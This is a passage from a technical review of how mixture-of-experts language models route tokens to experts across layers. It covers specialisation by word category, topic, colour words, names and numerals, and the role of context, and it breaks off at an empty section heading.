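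Part-of-speech labels are a poor match for two of the three categories in the *ST-MoE* account, colours and names. Colour words are usually adjectives or nouns, but most adjectives and nouns are not colours, so the figures for adjectives are almost no guide to where colour words are routed. Proper nouns include places, companies and weekdays as well as people. The numeral label is close to the third category, but the table gives the height of each peak without its layer.

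### Topics and individual words

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for specialisation by topic rather than token category and found little. They compared how often Mixtral's router chose each expert in different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text. At all three layers they examined, the first, middle and last (0, 15 and 31), the distribution was very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed slightly, mostly at the first and last layers. Lasy and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison and also found that routing stayed close to each subset's proportion of the corpus.

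These results are compatible with the part-of-speech figures for the same model. A philosophy paper and a biology abstract contain much the same mix of verbs, articles and commas, so experts could specialise strongly in any of these and still be used equally often on both texts. Jiang and colleagues suspected that routing followed syntax more than subject. Their evidence was a few coloured text samples, in which the indentation in computer code always went to the same experts.

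They also counted how often two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert, which would happen 12.5 per cent of the time by chance. Depending on the text, the figure was 13.6 to 14.9 per cent at layer 0, 23.6 to 28.4 per cent at layer 15, and 19.7 to 26.3 per cent at layer 31. Neighbouring words usually belong to different parts of speech, so the extra repeats at layer 15 suggest that routing there also reflects something the neighbours share, such as their phrase or subject.

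OLMoE's experts specialised more by subject than Mixtral's. At layer 0, the router included one particular expert among the eight it chose for nearly every token from scientific papers. If it had spread tokens evenly, it would have chosen each expert for 12.5 per cent of them. Muennighoff and colleagues thought that Mixtral's experts were less distinct because they had all started as copies of one dense network.

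They also measured specialisation for single vocabulary entries. For an expert and a token x, the score is

(occurrences of x that go to the expert) / (all occurrences of x)

At layer 7, counting only first choices, expert 3 received 78 per cent of the occurrences of "daughter" and 70 per cent of "wife". Expert 43 received 92 per cent of "Iran" and 86 per cent of "Egypt". If all 64 experts received equal traffic, each would get 1.6 per cent of all tokens, so 78 per cent for "daughter" would be a lift of about 50. Unlike the *ST-MoE* lists, these percentages measure how much of a word's traffic goes to the expert, but they don't measure how much of the expert's own traffic consists of family terms or place names. The published table covers only ten of the layer's 64 experts.

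Lists of words may describe newer models less well. Lasy and colleagues listed the 100 tokens that appeared most often when the router chose each expert, then used them to predict when it would choose that expert in new passages. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. In gpt-oss-20b, the lists scored between 0.278 and 0.315 at the five layers tested, with no clear trend from layer 4 to layer 20. Always predicting that the router would choose the expert would score 0.26. OLMoE's average was slightly better, at 0.342. But the researchers ranked tokens by raw frequency, so common words such as "the" probably filled much of the lists. Ranking by lift might have produced more distinctive lists and better predictions.

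### Category information in a small bilingual model

The most direct layer-by-layer measurement of mutual information comes from a very small model. Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained a decoder-only model with 86 million parameters on English and then gradually added German. They compared it with a baseline trained on a fixed mixture of the two languages from the start. Each model had eight layers, four of them sparse, and used three of eight experts per token.

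They tested both models on 12,000 sentences, each with one marked token, divided equally among three categories. "Lexical" tokens were mainly irregular forms such as "became". "Grammatical" tokens were regular past-tense verbs and auxiliaries. "Syntactic" tokens included conjunctions that introduce a subordinate clause. For each layer, they calculated the mutual information between these categories and the router's probabilities for all eight experts.

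| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English first, German added later | 0.0520 | 0.0384 | 0.1148 | 0.0207 |
| Both languages from the start | 0.1945 | 0.0674 | 0.2599 | 0.0739 |

Assuming natural logarithms, the maximum for three equally common categories is ln 3, or about 1.10. The peak of 0.1148 is about 10 per cent of that maximum, and the baseline's peak is about 24 per cent. Both peaks are well above the 0.002 that random routing produced at layer 5. When the researchers left the router at its untrained starting values and trained the rest of the model, the result was 0.027, about a quarter of the main result. An arbitrary linear function of the hidden states can separate categories a little because the hidden states already differ between categories.

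The values depend heavily on the training run. When Gopinath and colleagues repeated the experiment from another random starting point, the layer 5 figures were 0.089 with the curriculum and 0.113 without it, so most of the gap disappeared. The baseline's figure was much higher for English than for German in the first run (0.646 against 0.112), but lower in the second (0.078 against 0.213). Using four experts per token instead of three raised the curriculum model's figure to 0.238.

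The researchers conclude that specialisation is concentrated in the middle layers and declines in the last one. Layer 5 has the highest combined figure in both models, but layer 1 comes second in both, ahead of layer 3. For German in the baseline model, layer 1 is the highest.

The test also can't distinguish routing by grammatical category from routing by individual word. According to the published statistics, the English test tokens include only 17 different auxiliaries and 21 subordinating conjunctions, repeated across thousands of sentences. A router that responded only to the token, as *OpenMoE* (2024) reports for its model, could produce high mutual information on such a test without grouping words by grammar.

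### Early, middle or late?

Antoine and colleagues predicted part of speech from routing information after removing either the first or the last layers. In DBRX, DeepSeekMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, accuracy fell more when they removed the first layers. In OLMoE, however, Muennighoff and colleagues found that vocabulary specialisation was higher in later layers. The bilingual model's peak was at layer 5 of eight, so the results point variously to early, late and middle layers.

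Some of this disagreement arises because the measures capture different things. If "two" always went to one expert and "seven" always to another, the layer would have perfect vocabulary specialisation but no numeral expert. Specialisation on words can therefore rise in late layers even if specialisation on categories peaks in early ones. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that routing in later layers depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read. When the model reads "seven", a late router may respond to the likelihood that "days" comes next, which would weaken the link between experts and the category of "seven".

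The choice of baseline also affects the depth profile. When Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE's experts with the overall rate in each layer, they described the routing scores as bimodal. The sharp increase in late layers was in a different score, which measured how narrow a set of words each expert promoted in the model's output.

Broader categories, such as language and subject matter, have different profiles across layers. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same texts in many languages and found that routing differed by language in early and late layers but was much more similar across languages in the middle. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, identified mathematics experts by subtracting each expert's usage rate on general instructions from its rate on school mathematics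 problems. The experts with a difference above 0.3 were mostly in middle layers. Because this threshold applies to a difference rather than a ratio, it can exclude experts with a high lift. An expert that rose from 2 to 25 per cent would miss the threshold despite a lift of more than 12 relative to general text, while one that rose from 40 to 75 per cent would pass it.

The number of experts also limits how far these profiles apply to current models. The part-of-speech and vocabulary studies used models with 8 to 64 experts per sparse layer, while Kimi K3 has 896. With that many experts, a router could divide numerals into dates, prices and single digits, and a category concentrated in a few of OLMoE's experts could be spread over dozens.

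## What is known about colours, names and numerals taken separately?

Almost everything known about how language models represent colours comes from dense models, which have no routers. For names and numerals, researchers have also labelled individual experts in mixture-of-experts models, and these experts occur at many depths. But the work on how a model assembles a name from fragments, or encodes the value of a number, comes from dense models.

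### Colour words and human colour space

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether models arrange colours roughly as people see them, with "violet" near "purple" and far from "olive". This goes further than a probe that separates colour words from other words, which shows only that the model represents the two groups differently.

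To represent how people perceive colours, the researchers used CIELAB, a space with one coordinate for lightness, one for red against green and one for blue against yellow. Distances in it correspond to how different two colours look. The researchers took colour names from an existing survey in which 51 people had each named 330 colour chips. They gave each colour term the average position of the chips that people had called by that name, and kept the 18 most common terms.

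For the model side, they used three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They put each term into template sentences such as "the red skirt is there" and averaged the hidden states, which gave one vector per term at each layer. They then built two tables of similarities between every pair of terms, one from the model's vectors and one from CIELAB. The CIELAB similarity of two colours at distance d was

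exp(−0.001 d²)

This is 0.90 at a distance of 10, 0.08 at 50 and almost zero at 100, so all colours beyond a certain distance count as equally different.

They compared the tables using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. BERT scored 0.24 at its best layer and 0.19 on average. A τ of 0.24 is a modest resemblance, meaning that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on about 62 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, scored 0.23. On this measure, BERT's layers added almost nothing to what can be learned from the words that usually appear near a colour term.

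In a second test, the researchers fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to the CIELAB coordinates of the chips. The map's score was the share of variance it explained minus the share explained after shuffling the chips' coordinates. BERT's best layer reached 0.76 and ELECTRA's 0.78, compared with 0.72 for fastText. Averaged over all layers, the scores were 0.75 for BERT and 0.76 for ELECTRA, so no layer stood out. About 10 dimensions of the hidden state explained 40 per cent of the variance, and 30 to 40 explained about 70 per cent. Colour therefore seems to occupy a small part of the hidden state at nearly every depth.

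A much newer study, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), does find a difference between layers. It tested six decoder models with 26 to 42 layers, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and one of the six was also trained on images. The tests used plain descriptions such as "dark green" in ten languages, more fanciful ones such as "garden's darkest night" in six languages, and a set of standard colour chips.

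Like Abdou and colleagues, they compared a table of similarities from the model with one from CIELAB, but used centred kernel alignment. This method subtracts the average similarities from each table, scales both tables to the same overall size, multiplies matching cells and adds up the products. A result of 1 means the patterns are identical.

The scores ranged from 0 to about 0.2. For both sets of descriptions, they were highest in early to middle layers and then fell sharply towards the output. For the colour chips, they were higher and stayed high into later layers. The researchers also compared each model's colour geometry between languages. These scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.7 and were also highest in early layers. The models had learned an arrangement of colours that different languages partly share, but it was not much like human colour vision.

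This is probably the best evidence that anything about colour depends on depth, but it does not show that colour is located in the early or middle layers. Alignment compares colour space with the whole hidden state, most of which may represent other things. At the layers with the best alignment, linear probes classified colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy, even though the alignment was weak. Late hidden states are also used to predict the next token, which after "dark green" might be "jacket" or "paint", so their overall geometry could become less like colour space without losing colour information. Some colour information may also be lost, though, since Loyola and colleagues found that probes generally did better where alignment was higher (r = 0.70).

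Their hidden states were also averages over every token in a description. One description, "Garden's darkest night", contains no colour word, so the results concern the meaning of phrases more than the category of a token.

### Looking for a colour expert

The direct evidence on colours in mixture-of-experts models is still little more than the three colour names in the 2022 list. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write short labels for about a thousand experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3, based on the text each expert affected most. The nearest match to colours in OLMoE appears to be expert 20 at layer 4, labelled for adjectives and other descriptive terms about "personal traits, identities, and physical properties". Such an expert might receive "blue", but it would also receive "tall" and "French". Herbst and colleagues also trained probes for 58 concepts, including adjectives,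 numerals and proper nouns, but not colours.

Another place to look is a small model designed to make routing easier to inspect. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, gave each expert i a learned vector aᵢ, called an anchor. The router's score for a hidden state h is

τ (h · aᵢ) / (|h| |aᵢ|)

where τ is a learned constant (unrelated to Kendall's τ). The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the score depends on the direction of the hidden state and not its length. An expert receives the tokens whose hidden states point most nearly the same way as its anchor.

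The model had four layers, numbered from 0 to 3, with 256 experts in each. For layer 1, the researchers published six examples of experts that specialised in a category:

- weather ("tropical", "storm")
- superlatives ("best", "largest")
- possessive pronouns ("their", "its")
- time ("early", "April")
- education ("school", "students")
- forms of "make" and "give"

None of the six experts is for colours, personal names or numerals. This shows that "layer 1" has no special link with the three categories, though the model could still have experts for them, since the layer has 250 others. Layer 1 here is the second layer of a four-layer decoder, which is a different place from Layer 1 in the 2022 table.

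The anchors do not seem to produce the categories. When Ternovtsii and Bilak trained matched models with an ordinary linear router, the experts' tokens were about as coherent as with anchors. Three language models classified 44 to 54 per cent of experts as specialising in syntax, which included punctuation and suffixes, and only 18 to 37 per cent as specialising in topics or meanings.

The paper describes layer 0 as handling spelling and word fragments, and layer 1 as the place where themes develop. Its worked example, from a smaller version of the model, makes this boundary look less clear. The layer 0 router sent "December" mainly to an expert whose top tokens were "August", "September" and "July", and sent "film" mainly to one whose top tokens were "film" and "movie". Word categories can therefore affect routing in the first layer. The expert for months was also the second choice for "positive",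 with a weight of 0.19, so the label "months" describes only part of what it received.

Colours could be measured in the same way as parts of speech, using a list of colour words, a sample of text and each expert's lift at each layer. No published study appears to have done this, or to have compared the outputs of experts with human colour space.

### Assembling a name from fragments

Many names span several tokens. A tokeniser might split the surname "Malewezi" into "M", "ale", "we" and "zi", none of which identifies the name by itself. A decoder-only model can combine all four only at the last piece.

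In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues found that dense models build a representation of the whole word at its last token, mainly in early and middle layers. The models also did this for misspelt words and for unusual splits, such as "cats" divided into "ca" and "ts". As a test, the researchers took the hidden state from a word's last token and gave it to the model as if it were a single input token. The model could often treat it as the complete word, although it had never received such an input in training.

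Feucht and colleagues found a possible trace of the same process in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama models to identify the current token and the ones just before it. At the last token of a name such as "Neil Young", or of a word split into several tokens, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and suggest that the model replaces the individual tokens with a representation of the whole. The results show only that the individual tokens become harder for a linear probe to detect, so the information might remain in some other form.

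If mixture-of-experts models work similarly, a router in an early layer would respond mostly to fragments, while one in a later layer could respond to a complete name, at least at the name's last token. The labels from Herbst and colleagues are only partly consistent with this. The table lists some of them for OLMoE, whose 16 layers they number from 0 to 15.

| Layer | Expert | What the label describes |
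|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Pieces of proper nouns, surnames and specialised terms |
| 1 | 10, 29, 48 | Surnames, especially after first names |
| 4 | 10 | Surnames, sports teams and places |
| 7 | 31 | Proper nouns followed by a type of organisation or place |
| 7 | 49 | Middle pieces of proper names and rare surnames |
| 9 | 6 | Middle pieces of proper names, special characters and code for matching text |
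| 9 | 24, 31 | Names and titles, including those of institutions |
| 9 | 40 | Initials and the beginnings of surnames |
| 9 | 57 | Middle pieces and separators in web addresses, citations and surnames |
| 9 | 60 | Names and places from non-Western cultures |
| 11 | 2 | Capitalised first names |
| 15 | 16 | People's names, often after titles |

Experts for names occur from the second layer to the last. Zoph and colleagues' table lists one at Layer 1, among the first sparse layers of their encoder, and OLMoE has some at a similarly early position. OLMoE also has several in its second half, so its handling of names is not confined to the early layers.

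Fragments still have their own experts as late as layer 9, which is compatible with the studies of dense models. At "ale" in "Malewezi", the model has no access to the rest of the name at any layer. It can assemble the name at "zi", but it still has to process the middle pieces and predict what comes after them.

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested whether pieces of the same word go to the same expert in their four-layer model. They used 100 words that the tokeniser split into two to five pieces and put each word into ten sentences. The share of pieces that went to the same first-choice expert was 0.45 at layer 0, 0.43 at layer 1 and 0.46 to 0.47 at the last two layers, compared with 0.004 for random routing. The share changed very little with depth, but a four-layer model may be too shallow to show the stages that appear in larger ones.

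### What a name expert responds to

The labels briefly summarise a few strong examples, so a label about names may describe something else. More than half of the labels for layer 1 of OLMoE mention names or proper nouns, but most of these also mention technical, medical or scientific terms. The experts may be sorting pieces of uncommon words, including names.

Herbst and colleagues found that one of these labels was wrong. Expert 2 at layer 1 was labelled as responding to word endings in proper nouns, brands and technical terms, but it responded to whatever followed certain word beginnings, such as "We", "Of" and "up". It looked as if it specialised in names because some of these beginnings appear in "WeWork", "Offenbach" and "Wehrmacht", but they also appear in ordinary words such as "upholstered".

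Expert 60 at layer 9 is a less obvious case. Its label mentions Asian and African names in particular, and a second language model using that label recognised the expert's text well, with an F1 score of 0.88. But the tokens it affected most were fragments such as "iy", "az" and "awa", and it tended to promote similar-looking fragments. At "iy", for example, it raised the score of "ahi". The researchers conclude that it detects spelling patterns common in transliterated words. It may therefore have little information about whom or what a name refers to.

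Word counts by Muennighoff and colleagues independently support some of the labels. At layer 7 of OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues gave expert 3 a label about family members and expert 43 a label about geopolitical entities. In the word counts, expert 3 received most occurrences of "daughter" and "wife", and expert 43 received most occurrences of "Iran" and "Egypt". Muennighoff and colleagues counted where words went, while Herbst and colleagues started from the size of each expert's output, so the agreement is good evidence that these two categories are more than an effect of the labelling method.

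There is no equivalent count for personal names. The published labels don't show what share of all names each expert receives, and "proper noun" often includes places, films and companies. No published study appears to have followed a set of personal names through every router to see whether routing changes once the model has assembled each name from its tokens.

### Recognising a number and encoding its value

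A model can represent "47" as a numeral without representing how large it is. Identifying "47" as a numeral, like identifying "blue" as a colour, usually takes only the token itself. Representing the number's size requires a code in which 47 has some orderly relation to 48 and 57.

Tokenisation affects how models represent both names and numerals. Some models split every number into single digits. Others have tokens for groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". OLMoE's vocabulary includes "199", "255" and "999", for example. When "1987" is split into single digits, no token holds the whole value, so the model must combine the digits as it combines the pieces of a name. With longer groups, a single embedding can already encode a value of up to 999.

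Two studies of dense models describe how such values are encoded. Levy and Geva, in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), found a separate circular code for each digit. A digit d has the position

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

on a circle, like one of ten marks on a clock face, so 9 is next to 0 as well as 8. Their probes recovered individual digits much better than they recovered the value as one quantity. This could explain why models sometimes get one digit of an answer wrong and the others right, which produces an error of exactly 10 or 100 instead of a near miss.

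Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), fitted a different code to numbers from 0 to 99. It combines the plain value a with a pair of coordinates for each of several periods T:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This is called a generalised helix because a point that goes round a circle while also moving steadily in one direction traces a helix. The next table shows part of both codes for three numbers.

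| | 47 | 48 | 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value | 47 | 48 | 57 |
| Period 2 (cosine only) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.98, 0.19) | (−0.99, 0.13) | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Circle for the tens digit | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−1, 0) |

The component with period 10 represents 47 and 57 identically because both end in 7, so it encodes the same information as Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit. Their circle for the tens digit has the same value from 40 to 49 and changes at 50, whereas the component with period 100 changes slightly with every number. For numbers under 100, the two codes are so similar that a probe for one would probably have some success with the other.

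Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix's periods in the hidden states after the first layer of GPT-J, a dense model with 28 layers. For addition, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copied the codes of the two numbers to the position where the model had to answer. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then produced the code for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turned it into a prediction. So even within one model, the layer where a number's code appears could be the first or one past the middle, depending on whether the number is an input or the result of a calculation.

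### Experts for numbers

In mixture-of-experts models, the evidence is mostly about recognition. Herbst and colleagues list OLMoE experts for numerical values in formulas and technical identifiers (layer 4, expert 21), for numerical values in code and data (layer 7, expert 4), and for pairs or lists of numbers often followed by "respectively" (layer 7, expert 29). At layer 9, they list expert 50 for ranges and expert 54 for the separators in statistics and telephone numbers. As with names, these depths do not match the single early position in the 2022 table.

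Judging by their labels, number experts differ more by the context in which a number occurs than by its size. In late layers, some labels also describe what comes after the number. At layer 14, OLMoE has an expert for numbers that come just before units, dates or lengths of time. At layer 25, ERNIE-4.5 has one that uses numbers to predict words such as "letters" or "touchdowns". This late-layer pattern may partly reflect the labelling method. The language model that wrote the labels was also given the tokens that each expert promoted, which are much easier to interpret in late layers.

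A few experts are labelled with particular numbers. Expert 16 at layer 4 of Qwen3 responds mainly to the digit 8 and to historical dates. Qwen's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so an expert for "8" may just respond to one vocabulary entry. It isn't evidence of a code for quantity unless experts for 7 and 9 turn out to be related to it in some regular way.

Not every model sends numerals to an expert that looks numerical. In the worked example from Ternovtsii and Bilak, the model routed "1995" to two experts at layer 0. One expert's top tokens were listed as "Tri", "cost" and "red", and the other's list began with "national". "Red" might be a colour, but given the other tokens it could just as well be the end of a word like "hundred". The example covers one number in one sentence, so other numerals may have gone to different experts. Still, the same layer had a clear expert for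 months but no comparable one for the year, which came right after "December".

No published study appears to have joined the two lines of work by looking for circular or helical codes in the outputs of individual experts, or by checking whether routers send numbers with the same last digit to the same experts. If routers did this, a table of routing frequencies for "numerals" as a whole would hide it, because the ten digits would be spread over several experts and the category would look less specialised than it was.

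## Does routing follow the token itself or its context, and how does this change with depth?

Routing depends on both the token and its context. In the first sparse layers, a token usually goes to much the same experts wherever it appears, and context has more influence in later layers. This shift is partial and varies between models. The best-known claim to the contrary concerns OpenMoE, a 2024 model whose routing seemed to depend very little on context.

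### The case for token identity

*OpenMoE* concludes that routing follows the token and has little to do with context. The OpenMoE models are decoder-only. In the version with 8 billion parameters, one layer in every six is sparse, and each router chooses two of 32 experts. The paper plots where the router sent particular tokens. Most occurrences of "ed" went to a few experts, although the token can end many words, such as "preferred" and "led". So did most occurrences of "an", which can be an article or the beginning of "another". Some words with similar grammatical roles also shared an expert. "Can", "will" and "would" were among the top tokens of expert 31, and "have", "has" and "had" were among those of expert 30. The router spread most kinds of text, such as books and code, fairly evenly over the experts.

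"Ed" is a weak test of this conclusion because it marks the past tense in both "preferred" and "led", so a router that responded to meaning could also send both to the same expert. Wang and colleagues ran a more informative test with "apple", whose use changes between everyday text and computer code. They compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b chose for it at each layer. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts followed the same pattern. These are only two examples, but they contradict the claim that context hardly matters, at least for this model.

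### Why similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that the router is a matrix, which can enlarge the difference between two hidden states only by a limited factor. Similar hidden states therefore get similar scores.

Their Proposition 1 makes this more precise. Hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so let Π be the operation that keeps the part of a vector along the r main directions and discards the rest. Then

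‖Rhᵢ − Rhⱼ‖ ≤ ‖RΠ‖ ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖R(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector or, for a matrix, the most it can stretch a vector. The distance between two tokens' scores is at most the distance between their hidden states along the main directions, times the most the router can stretch a vector along those directions, plus a remainder from the discarded directions. The remainder is small if the main directions account for nearly all the variation.

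For example, in the four-expert layer from the first section, "blue" has the hidden state (2, 0, 1) and the scores 4, 0, 3 and 1. Suppose "navy" has the hidden state (1.9, 0.1, 1). Its scores are then 3.8, 0.2, 2.9 and 1.1, so both tokens go to experts 1 and 3. The hidden states are 0.14 apart, and this router's maximum stretch is 2.36. If Π keeps all three directions, there is no remainder, so the scores can be at most 0.33 apart, and they are in fact 0.32 apart.

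The bound applies to scores, and similar scores can still select different experts, because a tiny change can swap two experts that are nearly tied for the last place. Wang and colleagues tested how often this happens by keeping only the strongest 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in hidden states. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but more than 40 per cent of tokens got a different expert in sixth place.

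The converse of the proposition is false, because tokens can use similar experts without having similar hidden states. The altered router in the first section, for example, gave "blue" and "seven" identical scores. Real routers have far fewer experts than the hidden state has dimensions, so part of the hidden state always has no effect on their scores. The paper's abstract calls similarity between hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the proposition supports only sufficiency.

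If routing follows the hidden state, it should depend more on context in later layers, as attention adds information from other tokens. At the first router, the hidden state of "apple" is its embedding plus the output of one attention step. After dozens more updates, the hidden states of "apple" in a recipe and in a program may have little in common.

### Measuring the shift layer by layer

*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of token and context separately. The researchers used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which chooses 8 of 256 experts at each of its 40 layers, to generate 851 programs from one request for a sorting function. They lined up pairs of programs and compared the experts chosen at corresponding positions, both where the tokens matched and where they differed.

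They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The table gives their results for programs that still differed after compilation, with the approximate number of shared experts calculated from each figure. Two sets chosen at random would share 0.25 experts on average.

| Layer (from 0) | Same token: similarity | Shared experts (of 8) | Different tokens: similarity | Shared experts (of 8) |
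|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 6.6 | 0.101 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 5.4 | 0.103 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.495 | 5.3 | 0.190 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 5.2 | 0.223 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 4.9 | 0.194 | 2.6 |
| 26 | 0.433 | 4.8 | 0.188 | 2.5 |
| 34 | 0.483 | 5.2 | 0.156 | 2.2 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 4.6 | 0.118 | 1.7 |

At layer 0, having the same token adds about five shared experts. It adds a little over two at layers 14 to 26, and about three near the end. The same token still makes a large difference in the middle layers, so Hayashi and colleagues go too far in saying that context dominates there. Some of the overlap between different tokens may also be unrelated to context. At layer 14, the router chose one expert at 67 per cent of all positions, and an expert chosen that often will often be among those selected for both tokens.

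However, all the programs perform the same task, so the context never changes much, and same-token similarity would probably be lower in more varied text. In 20 pairs of programs that shared a beginning and then branched, it fell from 0.578 just after the branch to 0.294 after 200 tokens. Numbers were the least consistent kind of token. Even in programs that compiled to identical code, same-token similarity averaged 0.522 over all layers for numbers, compared with 0.668 for punctuation.

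Hayashi and colleagues suggest that *OpenMoE* missed the influence of context because it published results for only one layer, the third sparse one. This does not fully explain the result, because one layer in six is sparse, which puts the third sparse layer somewhere between the 13th and 18th layers of the model, well past the input. The OpenMoE researchers also said they had looked at other layers and found no significant differences.

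Early routing does not always follow the token either. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model in which "bank" shared only 14 per cent of its experts between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", even at the first layer. This is possible because the first router comes after an attention step. *Self-Routing* (2026) tested a design that has no router matrix and uses some of the hidden state's coordinates as routing scores. Each expert's list of most frequent tokens was noisier in early layers, and stable patterns, including one for numerals, appeared only from the middle layers on.

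### Which earlier components influence a router

A router's input is a sum, so its scores can be split into contributions from each part of that sum. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, did this for OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. With the scaling factor from normalisation held fixed, an expert's score is

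g · (embedding) + Σ g · (attention outputs) + Σ g · (earlier sparse-layer outputs)

where g is the expert's row in the router's matrix. A component that adds 5 to every expert's score has no effect on which experts win. Li and colleagues therefore measured a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across the experts, which is zero in this case.

In short passages of web text, the token's embedding strongly influenced routing in the first two sparse layers, but its influence then fell quickly. The scores from the embeddings clustered by part of speech, especially for function words. In OLMoE, attention outputs mattered more than expert outputs for roughly the first four routers, and less after that.

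An early routing decision can affect routing many layers later, and a few experts had an outsized effect. In OLMoE, the influence of expert 9 in layer 1 (counting from 0) peaked around layer 6 and was still large at layer 10. When the researchers removed its contribution to the scores at layers 5, 10 and 15, the ranking of the chosen experts changed far more than when they removed that of any other layer 1 expert.

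The token's identity may still affect routing after two layers, even though the embedding's direct influence fades quickly. Suppose an early router sends "seven" to a certain expert because of its embedding. That expert's output may carry information about the token to every later router, but the method attributes this influence to the expert. This would explain why Hayashi and colleagues still found a large effect of the token at layer 38. A probe for the token's identity would test more directly how much information remains.

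Li and colleagues also excluded the first token of each passage from their main results because its scores followed a different pattern. Testing colour words one at a time, with no text before them, may therefore give unrepresentative routing.

### Word senses and substitutions

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a word's meaning affects its routing in six models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two sizes of Mixtral, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick.

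In the first test, the same word appeared in two sentences, either in the same sense or in different ones, as with "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The researchers asked the model to define the word in its context and supplied the beginning of the answer, ending with the word itself. They then counted how many experts the two cases had in common. If a router chooses k of N experts, two random choices share k²/N on average, so they corrected the observed overlap o for chance:

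score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

DeepSeek-R1 routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections would share 0.25 experts on average. If two uses of a word share four experts, the score is (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.48.

In all six models, the average score over 1,000 pairs was higher when the word had the same sense in both sentences. The difference was usually largest in the middle layers and tended to be larger in bigger models, but it was only a few hundredths on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. Even words used in different senses shared far more experts than chance predicts. Sentences that use a word in the same sense may also be more alike in other ways, such as topic, so word sense alone may not explain the difference.

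The second test changed one word and kept the rest of the sentence the same. In "My last show was glorious!", for example, the researchers replaced "glorious" with "splendid", which means nearly the same, or with "notable", which does not. In every model, the substitute closer in meaning shared more experts with the original word. This is good evidence that routers group related words, but weak evidence that routing depends on context, because "glorious" and "splendid" probably have similar embeddings even before the model processes context.

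Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a larger effect of context by looking inside the experts. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how much they contributed to the output, taking the router's weights into account. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of their top 6.25 per cent of neurons, while samples from different domains, such as medicine and code, shared only 15 to 24 per cent. Much of this gap remained when the researchers compared only tokens that occur in every domain, so differences in vocabulary can't fully explain it.

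### Was OpenMoE undertrained?

Wang and colleagues believe that *OpenMoE* found that context had little influence on routing because the model had not trained long enough. They did not test this, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

OpenMoE was a weak model. After about 1.1 trillion tokens of training, it scored 26.2 per cent on a four-option exam, where guessing would score 25. But its routing of "ed" and "an" was almost identical at different stages of training, even after the developers greatly reduced the share of code in the data and changed the training task. The researchers thought routing became fixed early because sending a token to an unfamiliar expert would make the predictions worse. If they are right, more training of the same kind might have changed little. They also found the same token-bound pattern in DeepSeekMoE, so undertraining would have to explain that model's routing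 too.

An expert can keep learning, and so change what it does, while the router continues to send it similar tokens. When Zhou and colleagues compared successive versions of OpenMoE, the importance rankings of whole experts had a median correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for individual neurons. Between the first and last versions, the correlation for neurons was 0.45.

Longer training may weaken the link between routing and token category. In the small bilingual model, Gopinath and colleagues found that the mutual information between the two rose quickly, stayed steady, and then, after the eighth pass through the data, fell at every sparse layer. But they had been adding German gradually, so the drop may instead reflect the changing mix of languages. No study appears to have tested this directly by repeating the "apple" comparison on successive versions of one model.

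### How load balancing hides what tokens share

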